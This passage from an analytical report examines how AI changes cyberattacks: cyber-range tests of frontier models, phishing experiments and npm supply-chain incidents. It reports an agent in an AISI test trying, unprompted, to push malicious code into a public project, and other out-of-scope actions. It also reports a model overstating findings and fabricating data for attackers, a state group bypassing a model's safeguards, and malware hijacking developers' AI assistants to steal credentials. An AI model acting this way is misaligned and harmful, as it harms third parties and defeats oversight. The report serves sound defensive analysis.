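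Ten runs is a small sample. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the later one would still have come out this far ahead on The Last Ones nearly one time in five. The later version also finished Cooling Tower, which no earlier model had completed, in three runs, and this makes a real improvement more likely. AISI had received a later version of the same model, and Anthropic had not released a new one in the meantime.

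Cooling Tower matters to factories and utilities because it includes operational technology (OT). Mythos Preview's early failure there offers limited reassurance, because the model got stuck in the office IT part of the range and AISI learned little about how it would handle the industrial part.

Both ranges are easier to attack than a well-run company's network. The model starts with access to the network, no one is monitoring it, and it is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access, and that its chances against a well-defended network were unknown.

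### Finding flaws and exploiting them

AISI's short tasks require both finding flaws in programs and exploiting them, so these results don't show which skill improved. Finding a flaw means noticing a mistake that the programmers missed, and exploiting it means turning that mistake into something useful to the attacker, such as access to a computer. Both used to require scarce specialists, but a model could become much better at one than at the other.

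In controlled tests, AISI saw Mythos Preview find and exploit flaws by itself. AISI also notes that defenders have reported significant advances in finding flaws with recent models. Those reports may well be right, but companies that find more flaws after adopting a new model have often also started looking harder, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the model.

AI would help attackers even if it only got better at exploiting known flaws, because they seldom need an unknown one. Matthews quotes John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat group, as saying in the company's November statement that attackers mostly pursue "known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale." Many such flaws exist, particularly in factories, which are slow to install updates. Criminals have also begun to use AI on unknown flaws. SiliconANGLE reports that Google documented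 the first confirmed case in May 2026, in which criminals used AI to build a working attack on a flaw that had no fix.

### Zero Energy

AISI had also deliberately left a way into its ranges for the models to find, which weakens them as evidence. It designed its next range, Zero Energy, without a deliberate way in. Zero Energy simulates the IT network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Despite the name, it doesn't involve power stations or any industrial equipment.

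AISI spent five months on the range. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim is to test whether a model can find and exploit a path into such a network when nobody has planted one.

Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved AISI's Zero Energy range in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). A technical fault cut short one further run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, never succeeded, though Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that more time or different instructions might have helped it. Both Astra models also formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them, and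 built or repaired their own tools, which was new on AISI's ranges. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

The five hours in Constantin's headline is the time of the fastest run, which cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Herley's condition is that an attack's average gain must exceed its cost, so an attacker with a one in ten chance of success would need to gain more than $1,680 from a success to justify spending $168 per attempt. Finding a suitable victim and turning access into money would cost extra, and a real network might take many more attempts. Even so, the computing cost would deter few attackers who expect a ransom from a company.

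Several features of the test made the models' job easier. AISI had switched off the safeguards that developers use to make a model refuse or block harmful requests. OpenAI keeps them on for the public and offers a more permissive version only to approved security users. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they effectively started like an intruder who already has a foothold. The next version of the range will test starting from outside and starting from inside separately.

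The most important limit of this test is probably the lack of defenders. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the range ran automatic protection on its computers, but no person or AI responded to signs of an intrusion. Lohn's calculations, in which a defender who notices a small share of attempts can stop a very large number of attackers, depend on that response. A model that makes easily detected mistakes for 15 hours could pass this test and still fail against a company whose staff investigate alarms.

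*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, suggests that staying hidden is a separate skill from attacking a network. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on simulated network attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94 percent. Their evasion scores were almost the same, at 52 and 51 percent, even though Astra beat Zero Energy every time and Sol never did.

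Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. This appears to conflict with OpenAI's top risk rating, "Critical", which applies if, among other criteria, a model can devise and carry out a novel cyberattack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. AISI considers that Zero Energy supports the rating. "Hardened" has no fixed meaning, and Irregular's targets may have been harder. The two findings are compatible if the models can now defeat good standard defences but not the best ones.

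Zero Energy was also small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old equipment that most companies accumulate. A larger network gives an intruder more ways in but takes longer to search. All 23 successful runs attacked the same network. They are good evidence that these models can reliably break into it, but weaker evidence about other networks, since copies of an attack tend to succeed or fail together.

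AISI describes the result as a lower bound, because better tools, larger budgets or a person guiding the agent could all improve it. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which is unfortunate because the agents investigators have found in real attacks were mostly supervised by people.

### Two real campaigns

In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used its coding agent, Claude Code. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group bypassed the model's safeguards and targeted roughly thirty organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. During a ten-day investigation, it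 banned the accounts it identified and warned the affected organisations.

Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign. If each of the thirty targets counts as one campaign, people made 120 to 180 major decisions, which a small team could manage.

The share of work can be turned into a rough estimate of scale. If AI does a share $s$ of the work and human time is the only limit, the same staff can run

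$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

times as many attacks. That is five times as many for 80 percent and ten times for 90 percent. But the people also had to check what the model told them. According to Anthropic, Claude "frequently overstated findings" and sometimes fabricated data. It reported passwords that didn't work, and presented publicly available information as a secret discovery. If checking took up another tenth of the original workload, the tenfold gain would shrink to fivefold. Anthropic regards these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

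The 80 to 90 percent figure is open to question, and PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports that security experts were sceptical of it. Anthropic counts tactical operations, and a program that makes several requests a second will account for most of the operations in almost any attack, even though choosing the right thirty organisations may take more skill than making a thousand such requests. Anthropic could also see only what happened through its own product, so the group may have done other work elsewhere. A day after publication, the company corrected the speed it had reported from thousands of requests per second to thousands in total, often several per second.

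In the other case, the attacker was apparently after money. Google's investigators dated the attack to the second quarter of 2026 and published their findings that September. The attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used a group of AI agents to steal thousands of credentials, the passwords and digital keys that give access to accounts. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that the credentials belonged to third parties, so the harm spread well beyond the organisation first broken into.

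Planning, building and running the campaign took less than six hours, according to SecurityBrief Asia. The agents dealt with technical problems without an operator. ITPro compares the speed and scale to those of much larger and richer groups. But a person had started the campaign and given the agents their instructions. SecurityBrief Asia says Google's research shows an incremental shift rather than a sudden jump to full autonomy.

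Thousands of stolen credentials may come from far fewer victims, since one company can lose hundreds of them. Many may also be out of date or give access to nothing of value, and Herley found that stolen credentials have tended to sell for very little. The speed of the theft is more worrying than the total, because a company that reviews its alarms each morning could find that the theft had begun and ended overnight.

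In Herley's terms, the spies worked like Klara. They targeted a few valuable organisations, and AI did much of the work that each one required. The thief worked more like Carl and gathered whatever the agents could reach. Neither campaign tailored its attacks closely to each of a very large number of victims. Both stole information, and there is no sign that either stopped a factory or made a delivery fail, although the stolen credentials could make later attacks possible.

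## Gathering information and choosing targets

In the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected, AI did most of the work, but people still chose the roughly thirty targets. Choosing targets and researching them have always taken skill. Someone had to read a great deal of dull material, perhaps in a foreign language, to find the one fact that mattered. Almost anyone can collect documents about a pea factory, but few people understand both computer networks and food factories well enough to know which documents would help an intruder.

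An AI model can read and translate thousands of pages in the time a person needs for a few, and can sort them by any question its user asks. *Impact of AI on cyber threat*, an assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that looked ahead to 2025, judged that AI improves attackers' reconnaissance and social engineering (tricking people rather than computers). The NCSC's later *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* expected AI to keep making parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient. Intertek's *NCSC assesses impact of AI on cyber threats to 2027* quotes the NCSC as saying that attackers were "almost certainly" already using AI to research victims and process stolen data.

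The agency's view has changed little since. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, describes AI as unlikely to change what attackers want but "highly likely" to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. According to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, similarly expects AI to intensify existing activity, including reconnaissance, more than replace it with new methods. These agencies have access to secret evidence, so their agreement carries some weight, though outsiders can't check that evidence. "Highly likely" also describes how sure the analysts are that AI will have an effect, which could still be small.

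### Two phishing experiments

Experiments give a better idea of the size of AI's effect, at least for phishing, which means sending fraudulent messages that try to get the recipient to click a link or reveal a password. Spear phishing, the personalised kind, involves both researching a person and writing to them, so experiments on it can test whether AI can use information about a person to tailor messages more closely.

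*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* describes a 2024 experiment with 101 volunteers, recruited mainly around universities. Fred Heiding of Harvard and four colleagues told the volunteers to expect targeted marketing emails and explained the deception afterwards. They randomly split the volunteers into four groups of about 25. One group received an ordinary scam email, another an email written by human experts, and a third emails that AI had researched and written by itself. The fourth group also received AI emails, but a person could correct the AI's work before they were sent.

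The AI's emails did as well as the experts', and human corrections made almost no difference. The AI produced an accurate and useful profile for 88 percent of its targets. For 8 percent it found the right person but little useful information, and for 4 percent it profiled the wrong person. Doing the same work by hand for four targets took the researchers about 34 minutes each, while the automated version cost roughly four cents. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) published the same results in a journal as *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*.

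This experiment does not establish that AI matches human experts. In a group of 25, a measured click rate of 54 percent is compatible with a true rate of about 34 to 74 percent. The experiment also compared one good general email, which the experts wrote for their whole group, with emails the AI wrote for each person. The volunteers had told the researchers their field and where they worked or studied, which made it easier for the AI to find the right person.

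The newest comparable experiment is far larger. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026), Czybik, Kouam and colleagues sent simulated phishing emails to 7,741 addresses at a German university as part of its compulsory security training. They chose models small enough to run on a single graphics processor, with open weights that anyone can download.

| Type of email | Clicked in Heiding and colleagues | Clicked in Czybik and colleagues |
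|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by people | 12% | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | Not tested | 3.7% |
| By human experts, one email for the group | 54% | Not tested |
| Personalised by people, one recipient at a time | Not tested | 24.2% |
| Personalised by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Personalised by AI, with human corrections | 56% | Not tested |

This time people got a clearly higher click rate than the AI. They wrote 100 individual emails in nearly 12 hours, and 24 of the 99 that arrived got a click. The AI was far cheaper, at about 45 seconds and three cents per email. Its lower click rate is probably partly due to the weaker models used. In *AI Goes Phishing*, BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute behind the study, expects higher rates with stronger models and with people who have had no warning or training.

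The paper's headline result, that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate of generic phishing, probably overstates the effect of personalisation. The researchers could personalise emails only for people they had found public information about, but most of the generic emails went to other people, who seem less likely to click on any phishing email. Among people with a little public information, 12.7 percent clicked on a personalised email and 7.6 percent on a generic one written by AI. Among those with the most, the rates were 6.3 and 5.6 percent. Few generic emails went to people in these groups, so these smaller gaps are also uncertain.

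Surprisingly, the people with the most public information about them were the hardest to fool. Czybik and colleagues traced this partly to the models, which paraphrased long profiles and strayed from the concrete details in them, so the output fit these people less well.

Filters may not stop such emails. The university's commercial filters flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested them. A general AI model did much better in Heiding's experiment, recognising 97 percent of 363 phishing emails and raising no false alarms on 18 legitimate ones. But 18 emails are too few to show that the model would rarely block legitimate mail. A filter that wrongly blocked one legitimate email in ten, which no company would tolerate for long, would still pass that test about 15 percent of the time.

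Both experiments took place at universities, and neither tested what an attacker could do after a click. The number of clicks that would have led to a break-in depends on how well the account and the network behind it are protected. Factory staff may also behave differently from academics.

### Many firms, few suppliers

An attacker who goes through a supplier can reach firms without researching any of them. The number of firms depends on concentration, which is how heavily firms rely on the same few suppliers. Researchers have measured concentration best in software, because programs consist largely of free, ready-made components called packages. A package usually relies on other packages, which rely on still more. The program that prints the pea factory's pallet labels could contain hundreds of packages, and the factory's staff have probably never heard of any of them.

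In *Small World with High Risks* (2019), Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues examined npm, the main collection of packages for the programming language JavaScript. It held 676,539 packages in April 2018. Installing an average package meant trusting 79 others and 39 maintainers, the people who can publish new versions. Together, 20 maintainers could affect more than half of the collection.

The averages alone would not have revealed this. Let $T(p)$ be the number of packages that package $p$ relies on, directly or indirectly, and $R(p)$ the number that rely on it. Every such link adds one to each total, so

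$$\sum_p R(p) = \sum_p T(p)$$

and the average package is relied on by exactly as many others as it relies on, however concentrated the collection is. If five firms buy from a sixth and from nobody else, the six have on average less than one supplier each, yet a failure at the sixth reaches all of them.

*Original Sin of npm* (Robinson, Ikram and colleagues, 2026) finds the same pattern in known flaws. In a sample of about 1.08 million npm packages from a September 2023 snapshot, 21.6 percent had at least one known flaw among the packages they relied on. Only 23 of about 1,500 flaws accounted for half of the roughly 2.15 million cases in which a package inherited a flaw. Zimmermann and colleagues had earlier found that up to 40 percent of packages relied on code with a known flaw, but the two studies counted differently, so the lower figure isn't evidence that npm has become safer.

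Other collections are at least as concentrated. In *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities*, Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner (2026) modelled how better or worse upkeep of one package affects everything that relies on it in the main collection for the Python language. About 80 percent of the total effect came from 0.1 percent of the packages, or roughly 720 out of 718,750. npm may not deserve its reputation for long chains of dependencies. *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (2025) compared ten collections and found that the ratio of indirect to direct dependencies averaged 4.3 in npm and 24.7 in Maven, a collection for Java.

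All of these studies count packages, not firms. Most of the figures give an abandoned hobby project the same weight as a program that runs a thousand warehouses. A program may also contain a flawed package without ever using the flawed part. So "half of npm" doesn't mean half of the companies that use npm.

Publishing such figures helps defenders more than attackers. Attackers already know that popular software has many users, and a total doesn't show them how to attack it. Defenders can use the figures to identify the small number of packages and maintainers that most need protection. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that vetting about 140 maintainers, out of more than 150,000, would halve the risk from hijacked maintainer accounts.

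Unpaid volunteers maintain many packages, and the figures also help funders decide which ones to support. Tsakpinis and colleagues checked how well existing funding schemes target the packages with the most effect and found large differences between the schemes. One fund supported 97 Python packages, which accounted for 25.9 percent of the modelled gain from better upkeep and 38 percent of the modelled loss from worse upkeep. The operator of the database that guides the fund published these numbers in a post, *Showing our work* (2026), and admits to not being neutral.

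Zimmermann and colleagues made their measurements before today's AI models existed, so AI has added little to attackers' knowledge of which software is widely used. It could help more once an attacker is inside a supplier and has to choose targets from thousands of customers, as the SolarWinds intruders had to.

### Whether AI makes targeting precise

An attacker needs accurate information about a target to tailor an attack closely to it. AI models' false statements sound as confident as their true ones, as the spies in Anthropic's case discovered. Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026) reports that, in ordinary software work, a leading model invented nearly 28 percent of the upgrades it recommended. Sonatype sells tools for managing such upgrades, so it has an interest in a high number. Newer models that can look things up should make fewer of these errors, but an attacker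 still has to find the ones that remain.

Missing facts are a harder problem than false ones. Usually only the firms involved know how a plant has changed since it was built, what a supply contract obliges each side to do, and how long a factory could run on its spare stock. A model that lacks such a fact may make a plausible guess, and asking it again only produces more guesses. Stolen documents could supply the answer, and AI would read them quickly, but the attacker would first have to break in somewhere to get them.

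When any victim will do, an attacker can make up for a low success rate by sending more emails. Suppose an attacker emails 20 people at one firm. By Lohn's formula for independent attempts, a 10 percent click rate gives an 88 percent chance of at least one click, and a 4 percent rate gives 56 percent. With 100 recipients, even the 4 percent rate gives 98 percent. An attacker who needs only one employee at a large firm to click therefore gains little from personalising the emails. Wrong profiles also matter little here, since a 4 percent error rate wastes 40 emails in a thousand, at a cost of less than two dollars.

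Repetition also helps defenders. If one recipient in twenty reports a suspicious email, the chance that at least one person reports it is 64 percent with 20 recipients and over 99 percent with 100. How much a report helps depends on how quickly the firm acts on it.

Choosing targets works out similarly. In Herley's case, one target in 10,000 is worth attacking. If an AI model sorts targets correctly nine times out of ten, it will flag 90 percent of the worthwhile ones and 10 percent of the rest, so only about one flagged target in 1,100 will be worth attacking. Herley's attacker, who could afford 20 attempts per success, would lose money. An attacker who could afford 1,100 could carry on, but for each success would also attack about 1,100 firms that had nothing worth taking, and their staff would still have to deal with the intrusions.

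Repeated attempts help an attacker much less when the goal is to stop one particular plant. Someone sending phishing emails learns within days whether they worked. An attacker who misunderstands how a factory works may not find out until the attack fails or damages something else, and the factory's owners are then likely to change whatever the attacker had learned about.

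## Attacks through software suppliers

To stop one particular plant, an attacker needs knowledge that few people have. Altering a widely shared software component requires far less of it, because the firms that use the component will download and install it themselves. However, the attacker has little control over which firms those are.

### Who trusts whom

The pea factory trusts the software house that sells it the program for printing pallet labels. The software house builds that program from free packages and trusts the people who maintain them. Those maintainers rely on other people's packages, and everyone relies on collections such as npm to deliver the maintainers' packages as published. In this chain, the factory has a contract only with the software house.

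Software updates pass along the supply chain with little checking. A computer that downloads an update can verify that it came from the right account, but not that the account's owner meant to publish it. If an attacker takes over the account, the altered version looks like any other release.

Long chains make this more likely to happen somewhere. The average npm package depended on 39 maintainers in 2018. Suppose that each has one chance in a thousand of losing control of an account in a given year, a figure invented for illustration. The chance that at least one of them does is then

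$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{39} \approx 0.038$$

or about 4 percent. For a program that depends on 500 maintainers it is 39 percent, although every one of them is as careful as before.

Firms need to install updates because they also repair flaws that criminals already know about, but how quickly they do so affects their risk of installing a tampered release. In one of the cases below, the altered releases were available for 5 hours and 20 minutes. A software house that used the package and fetched new versions once a day, at a random hour, had a 22 percent chance of picking one up. With weekly updates the chance was 3 percent, and with monthly updates 0.7 percent. An automatic system that checked every hour would certainly have received one. *Dune-Inspired Malware Creating Supply Chain Havoc*, an article in the manufacturing trade press, passes on advice to wait before adopting the newest version.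 That works only if somebody inspects new releases in the meantime, and a firm that updates monthly leaves flaws open for an average of two weeks after a fix is available.

Factories are slow to install updates, which is a weakness against most attacks but gives some protection here. If a component's publisher withdrew it within hours of its release in August, a plant that installs the new label program the following spring will probably never receive it. The software house is more exposed because its developers download packages all day.

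Malicious code spreads mainly through popular packages that attackers have altered. EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study* reports on a study by researchers at the data company Databricks of about 5,400 malicious npm packages published between December 2025 and October 2026. Attackers had created most of the packages from scratch and altered legitimate ones in only 7 percent of cases, but the altered packages accounted for more than 99 percent of recorded downloads. On average, an altered package had at least 1,300 times as many downloads as a fake one.

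Downloads are a poor measure of victims, though. The Databricks figures are monthly totals for each package, so they probably include many downloads of clean versions. Firms also download the same package repeatedly. Sonatype counted 9.8 trillion downloads from four large collections in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 454,000+ Malicious Open Source Packages*. That is about 1,200 for every person on Earth, so machines must have made nearly all of them.

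### The main cases of 2025 and 2026

| Incident | Date | Reported reach | Reported harm | AI's part in the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nx | 26–27 August 2025 | Eight altered releases | Over 1,000 working access keys and about 20,000 files leaked | Shown |
| Shai-Hulud | September and November 2025 | Over 500 packages by late September | Stolen credentials, number unknown | Suspected |
| North Korean campaign | March 2025 to March 2026 | Four packages, one with over 100 million downloads a week | No total published | Suspected by some, not shown |
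| LiteLLM | October 2026 | One altered release | No total published | No evidence |
| Hijacked GitHub accounts | From 10 November 2026 | 4,837 accounts | Probable theft of credentials from at least 1,806 projects | No evidence |

#### AI shown to be involved

Attackers tampered with Nx, a free tool that developers use to assemble their programs. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, records the eight altered releases and how long they were available. The attackers tried to use the AI assistants already on developers' computers for reconnaissance and theft. SecurityWeek quotes the security firm StepSecurity as calling this the first known case of its kind.

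The figures for leaked keys and files come from *s1ngularity*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz. The stolen material was public for about eight hours before GitHub, a site where many developers store and share code, took it down, so other criminals could have copied it. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, found that the attackers had failed to obtain valid access and that no data had been compromised. Given what Wiz found, that can only be true of the systems AWS was investigating.

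Wiz's totals don't separate what the AI assistants found from what ordinary code found, so they don't show how much the assistants helped. The idea is still worrying because it shifts work from the attacker to the victim's computer. Herley's targeted attacker, Klara, has to put work into each victim, but here an assistant does that work at the victim's expense. Doubling the number of victims would therefore hardly raise the attacker's costs. If the method worked reliably, attacks tailored to each victim would become scalable even in Herley's strict sense. But it depends on the assistants complying, and AWS responded by making its own assistant better at rejecting requests to collect credentials.

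#### AI suspected

Shai-Hulud was malware that spread by itself from one npm package to others. CISA's alert of 23 September, *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), reported more than 500 altered packages. AWS gives 180 for the first wave, probably from an earlier or narrower count, and dates a second wave to late November. According to CERT Coordination Center's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025), some of the altered packages belonged to CrowdStrike, a large security company.

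Neither CISA nor AWS mentions any use of AI by the attackers. Analysts at the security company Palo Alto Networks suspected, from the style of part of the code, that an AI model had helped write it. That evidence is weak, and it has become weaker since, because so many honest programmers now write code the same way. Even if the analysts were right, the model would only have saved the attackers some time. The attack spread through ordinary automation, as NotPetya had eight years earlier.

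Related software caused three more waves of attacks in 2026. The Databricks researchers found that the waves in May and August each hit more than 100 packages. On 1 June, attackers altered at least 32 packages published under the name of Red Hat, a major supplier of business software. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, estimated that these packages were downloaded a total of about 80,000 times a week. Buyers who use only reputable suppliers are therefore still exposed to this kind of attack, though a reputable supplier may notice it sooner.

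The North Korean campaign was more selective about packages. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* concludes with medium confidence that one group altered four npm packages. MeriTalk's *amazon links north korea to open source software attacks* dates the announcement to 29 July 2026. The group altered a little-used package in March 2025, apparently as a rehearsal, then two popular ones, debug and chalk, that September, and axios in March 2026. Axios has more than 100 million downloads a week.

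AWS cites an estimate by Wiz that the attack on debug and chalk affected roughly one in ten cloud environments within two hours. Few attacks on record have reached so many organisations so fast. Being affected can't have meant being robbed, though, because losses on that scale would have been hard to miss. AWS believes the group wanted money and chose popular packages because that was far more efficient than attacking organisations one by one, which is also how Carl, Herley's mass attacker, would have reasoned.

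The suspicion that AI was used rests mostly on how people read AWS's announcement. The announcement includes a general passage about attackers using AI to write convincing code, documentation and false identities, but AWS does not link this to the four packages. The headline of Udinmwen (2026), *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*, goes further than the announcement. The group may well use AI, as many programmers do, but AWS published no evidence that the group used it in this case.

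AWS's general point is sound but limited. Many fake packages used to be recognizable by their broken English or thin documentation, and AI can fix both. But fakes accounted for less than 1 percent of the downloads in the Databricks study, so making them more convincing would at first improve the least effective form of attack. An altered version of a trusted package doesn't need to look convincing, because its users already trust it.

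#### No evidence of AI

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program use AI models from many companies. According to The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026), an attacker published an altered release in October 2026, the second such compromise that year after one in March. The operators of the main Python package repository quarantined the package. LiteLLM's director of security said the company was still working out how the attacker had obtained access. No count of victims has appeared.

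The published account contains nothing about the attacker using AI, though incidents like this easily end up in lists of AI attacks because the victim's product involves AI. Attacks on AI developers are also still a small part of the problem. In the Databricks study, packages aimed at their credentials made up between 1 and 4 percent of the total every month.

The November 2026 attack was much larger. Starting on 10 November, an attacker used 4,837 stolen GitHub accounts to alter projects that those accounts had permission to change. The Hacker News' *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (2026) gives counts from two security companies. Aikido found that the attacker tried 61,764 projects and the malicious code ran in at least 1,806 of them, about 3 percent. SafeDep counted 8,093 projects that received malicious changes in just under 40 hours, whether or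 not the code ran. Both counts leave out private projects, where companies keep most of their own software, so the true totals are probably higher.

SafeDep's count works out at more than 200 projects an hour, day and night. That is too fast for a person working by hand, but it doesn't show that an AI agent was involved, because an ordinary script can repeat the same change thousands of times, as scripts have for decades. Changes adapted intelligently to each project, for instance, would be evidence of AI, but neither company reported any evidence of AI use.

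AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which an AI agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project, although nobody had told it to attempt a supply chain attack. A human maintainer refused the code. The test was part of a series in which agents took out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards, and its investigation found no resulting harm.

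### Packages that do not exist

AI coding assistants have also created a weakness by sometimes recommending packages that don't exist. Usually the installation just fails, but an attacker can publish a harmful package under the invented name, so that the next developer who follows the recommendation installs it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) made the first large measurement of how often language models recommend software packages that do not exist. They had 16 models produce 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code in response to questions from real programmers and questions written by a model. They then checked every recommended package against lists of existing packages. Of 2.23 million recommendations, 19.7 percent were for packages that did not exist. The average rate was 5.2 percent for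 commercial models and 21.7 percent for open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59 percent.

These errors often repeat. The researchers took 500 questions that had produced an invented name and asked each ten more times. The same name came back every time for 43 percent of the questions and never came back for 39 percent. A recurring name is more useful to an attacker than a random one, but it is also easier for the collections to block in advance.

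*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026. Between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the packages they mentioned did not exist, about the same as for the better commercial models two years earlier. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model tested, did no worse than the others, so the earlier gap between open-weight and commercial models had closed among leading models. The November 2026 version of the paper replaces earlier ones, which gave higher rates partly because Churilov had counted some correct code as errors.

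Other recent results look worse because they measure something else.

| Study | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spracklen and colleagues, 2024 | 16 models, ordinary programming questions | 19.7% of recommended packages invented |
| Churilov, 2026 | Five leading models, the same questions | 3.6–5.0% invented |
| *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses*, 2026 | Eight models, several of them very small | 24.7% invented |
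| *Refusing the Impossible*, 2026 | 17 models, one question about a package that doesn't exist | 16 models accepted it as real |

*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) includes some models small enough to run on a laptop, and a firm that uses one to keep its code private should expect more errors than Churilov found. The example from *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) is closer to a trick question, because the user names the package and asks only how to use it. A single prompt chosen to illustrate the problem is weak evidence of how often developers meet it, but it does show that asking an assistant about a doubtful package is a bad way to check it. Even the model with the lowest error rate in that study attributed another nonexistent package to Microsoft.

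#### How often the error does harm

Churilov got some evidence by accident on whether attackers use invented names. A list of 104 names that all five models had invented was mistakenly public for about six months. In that time, somebody registered 1 name on the list and 24 of the 2,178 other invented names, which had never been published. Both rates are about 1 percent, so publication had no visible effect, though the groups were small enough to hide a modest one.

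At least one of the 25 registered packages contained malware. Nobody inspected the contents of most of the others, and some probably belong to researchers or defenders who reserved the names to keep attackers from using them. Churilov also found that the models still suggested at least 23 packages that had once hosted malware, which the collections had since removed.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the risk. About 3 percent of the models' answers contained an invented name. If 1.1 percent of those names are later registered, and one in 25 of the registered packages is malicious, the share of answers that would lead to malware is

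$$0.03 \times 0.011 \times 0.04 \approx 0.000013$$

or about one in 76,000. If every registered package were malicious, it would be one in 3,000. Both numbers assume that all invented names come up equally often, which they don't, and that the developer installs whatever the assistant recommends. For a single developer the risk is small. Across the many millions of answers that assistants give, even the lower figure would produce a steady trickle of victims.

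#### Reducing the risk

A simple check can reduce how often models invent package names. Spracklen and colleagues found that three of the four models they tested could recognise their own invented names more than 75 percent of the time. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025) had a model confirm that each package existed before it wrote the final code, which cut the share of invented packages from 7.48 to 3.63 percent. Telling the model to be careful achieved much less and made it recommend far fewer packages. *PackMonitor* (2026) aims to eliminate invented names by checking the model's output as it writes.

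All of these methods establish only that a package exists, not that it is safe. Spracklen and colleagues make this point about simple lists of known packages, which can't help once an attacker has registered the name. So a developer also needs to know who publishes a package and how long other people have been using it. A firm can limit its programmers and their AI tools to packages already approved. A factory that buys its software can ask the supplier whether AI agents are allowed to install new packages without human review. AWS expects the danger to grow as more firms allow this.

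### How much scale, and how much precision

The attacks of 2025 and 2026 reached many organisations with little effort for each one because the attackers used shared suppliers and ordinary scripts. The altered SolarWinds update reached thousands of customers in 2020, before any AI model could have helped. Of the five cases, only Nx has clear evidence of AI use, and it wasn't the largest.

AI could still be increasing the number of attackers even if no single case shows it. The Databricks researchers found that the monthly number of malicious packages varied fifteenfold, but when they counted each campaign as one actor, the number of actors stayed steady relative to all packages published. This is only mild evidence against a surge, because AI also helps honest developers publish more. If both groups grow at the same pace, the ratio stays flat while the number of attackers rises.

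Counts of malicious packages are even less informative about AI. In late 2025, AWS detected about 150,000 packages from a single campaign to collect digital tokens meant to reward free-software developers. The North Korean group altered only four packages but caused far more concern in the rest of the economy.

There is much less evidence of precision. The attackers mostly took credentials, which are useful in any network, so they didn't need to tailor the attack to a particular firm. The attacks were also poorly contained, since a popular package reaches many firms the attacker has no interest in. The Nx attack might have been an exception, because an AI assistant can adapt to the computer it runs on, but the leaked data don't show that the assistant found anything an ordinary search would have missed.

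Precision could come later, when the thieves choose which victims to pursue. A criminal with 20,000 stolen files has to make that choice, as the SolarWinds intruders did. AI can read and sort such files at low cost, and this would happen on the attacker's own computers, where the companies that count altered packages can't see it.

For factories and utilities, that second step matters more than the first. AWS and CISA report stolen credentials in these incidents but no halted production lines. But an intruder could still use credentials stolen from a software company in August 2025 to get into its customers' plants a year later, if the company never replaced them.

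## Attacks on industrial equipment

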